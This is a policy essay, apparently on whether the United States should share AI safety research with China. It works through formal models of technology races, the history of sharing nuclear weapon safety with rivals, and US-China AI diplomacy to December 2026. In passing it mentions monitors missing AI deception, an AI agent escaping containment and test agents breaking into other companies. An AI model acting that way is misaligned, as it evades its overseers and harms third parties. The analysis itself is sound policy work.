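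Refusing to discuss published work with Chinese officials protects the *tacit knowledge* behind it, which people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. A paper may describe a monitoring system without mentioning the ten versions that failed or how its engineers learned to interpret its warnings. A less experienced laboratory needs this knowledge above all to make the method work. A government could reasonably let its researchers explain a published method while being more careful about long staff exchanges.

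Companies don't publish everything that matters for safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies, and the median score for identifying risks was 16%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete accounts of how a disaster might happen, and no company had published estimates of how likely or severe the risks were. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are hiding such estimates or never made them. If the estimates don't exist, they can't leak, and an exchange would mainly reveal how little each side has done.

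The most sensitive questions in dangerous-capability tests, the techniques for getting the best out of a model, and the results for unreleased models also tend to stay private, with good reason. The case for secrecy is weaker for safety methods that a laboratory tried and abandoned. Knowing that a certain monitor misses certain kinds of deception could keep a Chinese laboratory from relying on it, but would help that laboratory very little in building a better model. It might save researchers some time, which their employer could then spend on capability, but that risk seems small compared with the value of the warning. A bigger obstacle may be that the American company would have to admit its monitor failed, which it might not want its American competitors to know either.

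## What models of technology races predict about sharing

A country that receives a new safety method can use it to make the system it was already building safer, or to build a more powerful one at the same risk as before. Economists and political scientists have written formal models of this choice. The models use mostly invented numbers, so they can't show how dangerous AI is, but they do show what has to be true for sharing to help.

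### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. In a race between two teams, each has a capability *c* and chooses how much care *s* to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the higher *c* − *s* wins and builds its system. That system works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

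A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, where *e*, or *enmity*, is how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests an enmity close to 1.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake, the follower has to take less care than the leader by slightly more than *D*. If the leader's care is *s*, the follower can therefore expect about *s* − *D* from overtaking. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its care until the follower is indifferent between the two:

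*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

If the leader took more care than this, the follower would overtake it. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can take full care and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief explanation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager obtain it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their version, the follower's care is (1 − *e*)*D*/*e*, which is *D* less than the leader's, as the derivation requires.

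With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by cutting its care to just under 0.2, but its payoff would be about 0.2, roughly what it gets by accepting defeat (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If the lead were only 0.1, the leader's care would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

### Cheaper care and a smaller lead

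Safety knowledge has no place in this formula, because every unit of care slows a team by the same amount. The following extension adds it and is not part of the published model. Let each unit of care cost *k* units of capability, so that the team with the higher *c* − *ks* wins. To overtake, the follower now has to take *D*/*k* less care than the leader, and the same reasoning gives

*s* = *D*/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1.

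Suppose joint research produces a method, new to both teams, that halves *k* from 1 to 0.5. In the example, the leader's care rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But if the joint work also halves the lead to 0.1, care stays at 0.4 and the chance of disaster at 60%. If it cuts the lead by only a quarter, care rises to 0.6. Sharing therefore lowers the risk only when it cuts *k* by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead.

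A published result from Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this. They found that disaster always becomes less likely when capability matters more relative to cutting corners. Halving how much care slows each team has this effect, because it is equivalent to doubling both teams' capabilities. The fall in the lead matches Bucknall and colleagues' concern that joint safety work could advance a rival's AI.

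The result also depends on who has the method first. If only the leader has it, the leader can take full care by giving up 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own care below 0.3 to overtake, and winning that way is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets by accepting defeat. Giving the follower the method would then lower the leader's care from 1 to 0.8, because the follower would have to give up less to overtake. If only the follower has the method, the leader's care is about 0.27, and sharing raises it to 0.8. On this reasoning, a country that is ahead gains by learning its rival's safety methods but loses by sharing its own.

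That conclusion is too strong for AI, because it assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. American and Chinese systems are both in use, and the case for sharing while competing is that a rival's accident could harm you. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the losing team's care also affects the chance of disaster. Both teams then take less care, because each team's care slows it down but provides only part of the protection. Their model doesn't include shared safety methods, but greater care by the losing team presumably matters more in such a race than in one where that team builds nothing.

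Lowering enmity has the same effect in the formula as reducing how much care slows a team. If *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's care doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 without any new technology. If *e* rises to 1, care falls to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing that lowers enmity could therefore help even when it cuts the lead and the slowdown from care by the same proportion. In the example where both halve, a fall in enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 raises care from 0.4 to 0.5. But a joint project that ended in accusations of theft would raise enmity.

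### Knowing how strong the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, a team can gain relatively little by taking less care. Their formulas for two teams give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 0.4, *e* = 0.5 |
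|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 82% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 73% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking less care would win the race. With private information, each team knows only its own capability and takes less care if it is weak, so the winner is careless only if both teams are weak. With full information, both capabilities are known, and the leader takes less care if its rival is close behind, regardless of how strong the two teams are. At high *µ*, a close race is more likely than two weak teams, so full information is more dangerous than private information. At low *µ* and low enmity, full information can be safer, as in the last column.

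Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to their model, so a team that is still ahead after subtracting what it gives up for safety is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. A net lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 73% chance when *m* is 10. In their simulation with high enmity, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and safer for each to know only its own when *m* is above that. They conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a race, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and becomes dangerous near the end.

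The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. An honest Soviet account might have prevented some of that build-up, although a single case can't show that models of technology races explain what happened.

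These results concern *c*, how capable each team is, whereas safety knowledge changes *k*, how much taking care sets a team back. The finding about information could therefore be an argument against exchanging test scores for unreleased models, but not against sharing a method for containing agents. This concern is weaker for released models, because Epoch AI and Britain's AISI already publish estimates of how far apart the leading systems are.

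### When a safer technology invites more risk

In the extended formula, the leader gives up the same amount of capability for care, 0.4, whether *k* is 1 or 0.5, so the whole benefit of the new method goes to extra safety. A real government might take some of it as extra speed or power. This would be *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes each risky act less dangerous. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss.

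Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new military AI system has a 25% chance of causing a disaster if a country uses it at full power and a 5% chance if the country uses a weaker version. Both countries choose the weaker version. Shared research then cuts the risk at full power to 15%, and both countries accept that risk and switch to full power. The technology is safer, but each country's risk has tripled, from 5% to 15%. If the research had cut the risk at full power to 3%, the same decision would have made both countries safer.

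*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time, through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so states have a reason to wait. In the model, losing to the rival is bad but never as bad as a disaster.

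In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind waits. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, and only further reductions would lower the likelihood again. These figures assume the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour their incentives allow.

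Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the work can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also concentrate on making a weaker system safer, so that states choose it over a stronger one. As an example, Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to use them too early. A shared method for making military AI more reliable could similarly weaken the understanding between Trump and Xi on human control.

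Risk compensation is a weaker objection when the rivals are very hostile, because they may be willing to use even the most dangerous version of the technology. In that case, making it safer reduces the risk. Americans who think losing to China would be catastrophic therefore have less reason than others to fear that safety research will encourage recklessness, since they believe both countries are already prepared to take great risks. They still have reason to worry that sharing the research would shrink the American lead.

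The two models can give different answers about how the size of the lead affects safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always means less care. Stafford and colleagues find the opposite when enmity is high and the state that is behind has a good chance of winning with its current capabilities. That state takes more risks while it is behind, then becomes more careful once it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the state that is behind is weak, a smaller lead is more dangerous in this model too. Chinese laboratories are a few months behind and have capable AI systems of their own, so they look more like the capable follower than the weak one. Whether the two governments are hostile enough for the result to apply is a matter of judgement.

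*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. This was not one of the researchers' two preregistered predictions, both of which failed. In particular, raising the maximum risk to the player from 0.6 to 0.9 did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. That is slight evidence against risk compensation, which requires people to respond to changes in risk, but a null result in a laboratory game is weak evidence about governments.

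### Models from 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time in response to each other. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Disaster is possible only when at least one firm's capability is past a threshold. In the simplest version of the model, disaster then occurs at a constant rate *λ*. Safety research moves the threshold forward at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

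Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because racing ahead is more profitable. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain a safe pace, and racing all the time is no longer stable. Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

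Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.6. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* lies between them, so the firms might race or might keep to a safe pace. If shared research speeds up safety progress to *g* = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing is no longer stable. If shared research instead lowers *λ* to 0.4 and leaves *g* alone, the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace. Shared research can support restraint by helping safety keep up with capability, or undermine it by making it less dangerous to run ahead. One method may do both. A better way to monitor agents, for example, could help developers learn to control the next generation of models and also make them more comfortable deploying the current one too soon.

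Fudenberg and Koh also find that when firms hide new models until deployment, a long delay before deployment can make a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. This finding differs from the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team makes a single choice. When rivals can react to each other, knowing what the other has built lets them reward restraint. A government that wanted agreed limits would therefore have more reason to exchange capability results than one that only wanted to make its rival's systems safer.

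In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines how much additional safety work helps if nobody slows down. Gan models three laboratories during the period in which AI takes over AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Forcing every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1% and extends the period to 69 months.

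These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The gap between the two policies also depends partly on his assumption that extra computing power for safety has sharply diminishing returns, so that quadrupling it speeds up learning by only 50%. In the model, safety knowledge is valuable but a poor substitute for time. A year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, but laboratories in a race get few such years.

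Gan finds that laboratories would stop racing if they shared their capability findings, not just their safety research. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, and each would slow to the pace of the common limit. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, finds that two equal teams with full information take no care at all, because either can still win by cutting corners. Instant publication removes that incentive because it leaves nothing for a faster laboratory to win. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals. Two governments that wanted this effect would need something close to joint development.

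*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another use of sharing, a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both countries can have reason to keep the bargain without outside enforcement, but when the prize for leading is large, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between them. In a bargain like this between the United States and China, Washington would have to share things Beijing wanted, not only things that made Chinese systems safer.

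### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each competitor as a single actor, a doubtful assumption for both countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to artificial general intelligence, lists its omission of private competitors as one of its limitations. It also takes the speed of safety learning as given, so it can't show what faster learning would do.

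In *Racing to the Precipice* with full information, the winner takes more care when the gap between the best two teams is larger. The average gap is a third of *µ* in a race between two states but a seventh of *µ* in a race between six laboratories, so more laboratories mean less care. The best two laboratories may also both be American, in which case neither sharing with China nor refusing to share would change the gap between them.

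*Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out repeated dealings between rivals. In practice, the United States or China could share a few safety methods and stop if the other shared none in return. Fudenberg and Koh let rivals respond to each other in this way, but the amount of safety knowledge in their model doesn't depend on what the rivals share.

Spying could make secrecy less useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can choose to disclose or steal information, though they mention that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In the extended formula, stealing capability knowledge is worse than sharing both kinds of knowledge, because theft shrinks *D* without changing *k*. If Chinese spies can already learn what American laboratories know about capability, refusing to share safety methods protects less of the lead than it seems to.

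In all these models, a disaster also ruins everyone or ends the contest. The break-in at Hugging Face did neither, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. Developers can learn to be careful from accidents of this size, but a developer that bears only part of the damage has less reason to prevent them than a team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which loses everything if its own system fails. The models also can't be used to estimate the value of incident reports, because nobody in them survives an accident to learn from it.

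## What the United States shared with nuclear rivals

The United States has faced a version of this choice with nuclear weapons. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power protect its weapons from accidents, theft or unauthorised use. The United States told the Soviet Union about its coded locks in the early 1960s and worked closely with Russia from 1994. China got much less help than its scientists asked for, and Pakistan received only the simpler kinds.

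Ding asks whether a government was able to help a rival, while earlier explanations concentrated on whether it wanted to. A government can share a simple technology by giving an outline, because the other side's engineers can work out the rest. A complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work together on some of their most secret equipment, which they will do only if they already trust each other. Ding's two-by-two design combines complexity with trust, and sharing should fail only when the technology is complex and trust is missing.

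| | Weak ties between the scientists | Strong ties between the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Sharing can work (Soviet Union, 1961–1963) | Sharing can work |
| Complex technology | Sharing fails (China, 1990–1999) | Sharing can work (Russia, 1994–2007) |

### Telling Moscow about the locks

In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases in Europe with members of Congress. He saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier, who could have done little to stop the pilots if they had decided to take off.

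A permissive action link is a lock that stops a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, which their superiors release only when the president has authorised the weapon's use. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, sent him options in May 1962, and by early June there was a crash programme to fit the locks to American weapons in Europe, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

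In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He hoped the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. In 1963 American scientists also raised the idea with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash, a network in which scientists from rival countries meet unofficially.

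The United States could share the idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons without handing over a lock or a drawing. Soviet engineers could certainly build a switch that needed a code, but they may not have had the idea, or known that the Americans thought it practical and worth the money. The speech revealed little about how to defeat the American locks, since knowing that a lock needs a code doesn't help anyone open it. It did carry some risk, because an enemy who knows that weapons need a code has more reason to attack the headquarters that sends it.

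The Americans were still deciding how far to trust the locks on their own weapons. In August 1963 officials postponed a decision on fitting them to Minuteman, the main American long-range missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said much later that the Air Force had installed the locks but set every code to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied. If Americans still disagree about whether their own crews used the locks properly, outsiders had little chance of checking what Soviet crews did.

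There is good evidence that Washington shared the idea, and Soviet forces did come to use coded blocking devices. The evidence that they did so because of what Washington shared is much weaker. Soviet leaders had worried about disloyal officers since long before McNaughton's speech and kept warheads away from the units that would fire them, so they might have developed locks anyway. The speech was probably still worth making, since it took so little effort that even a small chance of preventing an unauthorised launch would justify it.

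### What China asked for

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes the nuclear exchanges with China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He helped create those exchanges, so he is also defending his own work.

China first asked for help with permissive action links in 1982, before the period Ding studies. The request went to Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, when he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts also let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. Agnew took the request to Washington, where officials at the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

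The treaty was a weak reason to refuse. It forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967, and China had done so in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The locks had also changed since 1962. American engineers had built the newer ones deep into the warhead so that a thief could not simply bypass them with new wiring. Explaining how to build in such a lock means discussing how the warhead arms and fires, and fitting one to a Chinese warhead would have required the same details about the Chinese design. American officials feared revealing secrets about their warheads and perhaps ways to bypass their own locks. The Chinese feared revealing the flaws in a small arsenal to the country most likely to attack it. The requested device was therefore complex, although it had the same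 name as the one McNaughton described.

China seems to have needed help making its nuclear weapons safer. In a May 1994 white paper, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making their weapons work and relied on careful handling to prevent accidents. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at any single point in its explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. The Chinese warheads apparently did not meet this standard, and they also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely.

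Contact between the scientists was extensive by then. Chinese physicists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1970s, and some had worked for long periods at its accelerator, outside the classified areas. Americans returned to Lop Nur in 1990 in a party of five, and their hosts knew that three of them had ties to US intelligence. In February 1994 Chinese weapons scientists toured Los Alamos and two other laboratories. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the Lop Nur visit, but the Department of Energy refused.

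In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the main Chinese weapons centre at Mianyang. His hosts were particularly interested in making weapons safer by design, and he recommended including this in a joint programme. The State Department restricted the programme to preventing proliferation and to safeguards, meaning ways to measure, guard and account for nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised it. The two sides began joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to protect nuclear material. But the Americans lost their close contact with the Chinese weapons designers, and the programme did not include the locks.

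### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American companies had helped China's missile programme while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. The committee then looked into spying at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. In its report, finished in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

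Soon afterwards, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. A group of scholars at Stanford University went further and called several of the Cox committee's conclusions unwarranted.

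The theft was real, but nobody has shown that the exchanges made it possible. The joint projects started in 1997, so they can't have been the source of information that China already had in 1995. The earlier visits could in principle have been the source, but Hecker maintains that the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven.

After the Cox Report, Congress and the US agencies strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons centre and by then one of its senior advisers, told Hecker that he supported resuming cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the Chinese programme, first required a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but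 not to "beneficial". Hu said the general insisted because many Chinese people had believed the report, and the scientists who had built China's bomb found that even friends and relatives thought they had copied it.

Work with China's civilian nuclear agencies recovered for a time. The two governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped hold unofficial talks at the centre in July.

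### How American and Russian scientists came to trust each other

The Russian case began with a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Private scientists took the first step in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

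The governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable got shorter showed how powerful the explosion was. Each side had to let its rival's weapons scientists bring equipment to its test site and work there for weeks.

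In July 1989 the same American environmental group measured the radiation from a nuclear cruise missile aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. The detector easily picked up the uranium and plutonium, which confirmed that a warhead was there. Such a measurement can also inadvertently reveal clues to a warhead's design, so researchers later worked on equipment that would take the measurement but show the inspector only a yes or no, much like the sealed tests that Bucknall and colleagues discuss for AI.

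In December 1994, six years after the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. Specialists who had often met during the earlier experiments could now discuss how to store and transport warheads safely and protect them from intruders. They exchanged only unclassified information, so neither side had to hand over a design. Ding treats this as the case in which rivals could share a complex technology because trust already existed between them.

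### Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of one. The United States paid for training and for equipment such as fences and detectors, but it did not provide its coded locks. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state, so the legal objection was much stronger than it had been for China. Pakistani officers also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Sharing fences but not locks fits Ding's distinction between simple and complex help, but it fits the legal and political explanations just as well.

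### Unable to share, or unwilling?

The older explanation, based on motives, accounts for the same results. A government helps a rival when it badly fears an accident there, when helping does little political damage at home, and when it doesn't expect the help to make the rival bolder. Kennedy's officials had just been through the Cuban crisis. In the 1990s the Soviet collapse had left thousands of warheads in a country that could hardly pay the people guarding them. China's arsenal was smaller and looked more stable, and helping China became very damaging politically after the Cox Report. Locks might also have led to risk compensation by encouraging China or Pakistan to keep warheads mounted on missiles instead of storing them separately.

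Hecker's account mostly supports the older explanation for China. American and Chinese scientists wanted to discuss warhead safety, but the State Department stopped them before anyone found out whether the knowledge was too hard to pass on. He calls the Washington bureaucracy "stifling" and says most officials worried about espionage and China's links to Pakistan and North Korea. American scientists had weaker ties with the Chinese than with the Russians partly because Washington kept those ties weak. If politics determines both the ties and the sharing, the ties may explain less than Ding's table suggests.

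Ding could reply that the same American administration gave its laboratories much more freedom in Russia, where the scientists knew each other better. But Russia also had far more testing experience than China. By Hecker's count, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out about 45. A Chinese designer who overheard something about an American warhead could therefore have learned a lot from it, whereas a Russian designer probably learned little new. An American official had good reason to be stricter with China even if he trusted both designers equally.

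A possible counterexample appears in Hecker's 1994 white paper, which suggested that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had begun to work together only in 1992, after three decades of separation. If the suspicion was right, Russia shared a complex lock with China after their scientists had been in contact for only about two years, because both governments wanted it to. But it was only a suspicion, and what Hecker has since found in Russian publications mainly concerns weapons science, with little on safety.

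Four cases can't settle the question because the countries differ in too many ways at once. A better test would be a case in which a government firmly decided to share a complex safety technology and its engineers then failed to convey it for lack of trust. None of the four shows that clearly. Ding's explanation best accounts for how far sharing can go once both governments want it, including why a speech was enough in 1962 and would not have been in 1994. The older explanation better accounts for why China got so little.

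### Is an AI safety method a simple lock or a complex one?

Matheny refers to the lock of 1962 when he calls for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link. Some AI safety knowledge resembles that lock. For example, the rule that an agent in a hacking test must not access the internet without a person's approval can be stated in one sentence, and any competent laboratory could apply it without American help.

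Enforcing that rule is more like the lock of the 1990s. Engineers have to know how the agents behave, which tools they can use and where the sandbox connects to other systems, all of which differ between laboratories. OpenAI presumably knew before July 2026 that its test agents should not break into other companies. To help a Chinese laboratory with this kind of problem, American engineers would need to see its systems and would probably reveal something about their own.

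For this reason, RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on risk management procedures and incident reporting. That is sensible for now, but it limits sharing to the kind of knowledge that China could mostly work out for itself, as the Soviet Union perhaps did with its nuclear weapon locks.

Sharing AI safety research differs from sharing knowledge of weapon locks in several ways. An engineer can enter a wrong code and see that a weapon stays locked, but a safeguard on an AI model may pass every test and fail the next day because a user has found a new way around it. Kennedy's government also owned the weapons it put locks on, and McNaughton could describe the locks without asking a company. Today companies have most of the knowledge about AI safeguards, which makes it harder for a president to promise an exchange. But it also means that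 the scientists start with more contact. American and Chinese AI researchers read each other's papers and often trained at the same universities, while the weapons designers of 1962 had hardly met.

A bigger problem is that a method for containing this year's AI agents may be useless against next year's. The idea of a coded lock stayed useful for decades, so it hardly mattered if the other side took five years to adopt it. Nearly two decades passed between the first Chinese visits to Los Alamos and the first joint projects. If trust between AI engineers takes even a third as long to develop, they will have to start long before they know which methods they need to share. RAND draws the same lesson from the nuclear case, arguing that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now.

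Safety is also harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons, though even there the separation was less clear than the example of the lock suggests. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. Research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, indicates that the tests of those years did produce safer warheads, along with smaller and lighter ones that later allowed China to mount several on a single missile.

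Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, including how they trained young scientists and checked computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons centre along similar lines. This is awkward for supporters of close cooperation, because the contact that lets engineers pass on tacit knowledge about safety also shows visitors how a good laboratory is run, which is useful for building anything. Chinese AI laboratories are already good and only months behind, so they have less to learn from such contact than the weapons centre did in 1994, but they would still learn something.

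### The arms race went on

Sharing did not end the weapons competition in any of these cases, and the American officials who shared didn't expect it to. The US arsenal was growing when McNaughton gave his speech and reached about 31,000 weapons in the mid-1960s. The Soviet arsenal eventually passed it and reached 41,000. Treaties limiting particular weapons did more to slow the competition, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* credits them with repeatedly slowing or even halting nuclear developments among America's rivals. Unlike the locks, the verification experiments contributed to such limits, since the test treaty of 1974 finally came into force in 1990.

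The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, New START, expired in 2026. Russia now has roughly 5,450 nuclear weapons and the United States 5,200. China has perhaps 600, and the US government expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

In October 1994, Hecker and his colleagues spent a week at Mianyang discussing possible joint work. That same week, their hosts' organisation exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur to test the principles of a more advanced warhead. This was a small example of cooperation alongside competition, though Hecker did not notice it at the time.

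## What the two countries have exchanged on AI so far

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had produced several statements on AI and a few channels, but neither had announced a technical exchange. A *statement* records what both sides believe or intend, and a *channel* is an agreed way to talk. In a *technical exchange*, one side gives the other something its engineers can use, such as a test method or an account of how an AI agent escaped. By contrast, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions six years before their governments agreed to discuss how to guard warheads.

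| Date | What the governments did | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Statement | Agreement that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | Met in Geneva | Channel | One day of talks and no second round |
| November 2024 | Discussed nuclear weapons in Lima | Statement | People should control the decision to use them |
| December 2024 | Renewed their science agreement | Channel | Five more years, with AI left out |
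| May 2026 | Met in Beijing | Statement | A promise to hold AI talks |
| September 2026 | Set up the Super Intelligence Dialogue | Channel | A first session and a plan for an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Met in Shenzhen | Statement | A spoken understanding on military decisions |

### From Bletchley to Beijing

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but accepted no limits. The two countries have rarely signed the same text on AI since then, although in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution at the UN General Assembly. China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, which China did sign.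 A year later, 35 countries meeting in Spain affirmed that people are responsible for what AI weapons do, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. At the talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the American delegates raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese delegates complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Beijing's choice of a specialist on the United States fits Seth Center's complaint that the Chinese side was more interested in geopolitical advantage than in AI.

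In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement changed little in US policy, because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already made the same commitment. The main gain was China's agreement, which American officials had been urging. But little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

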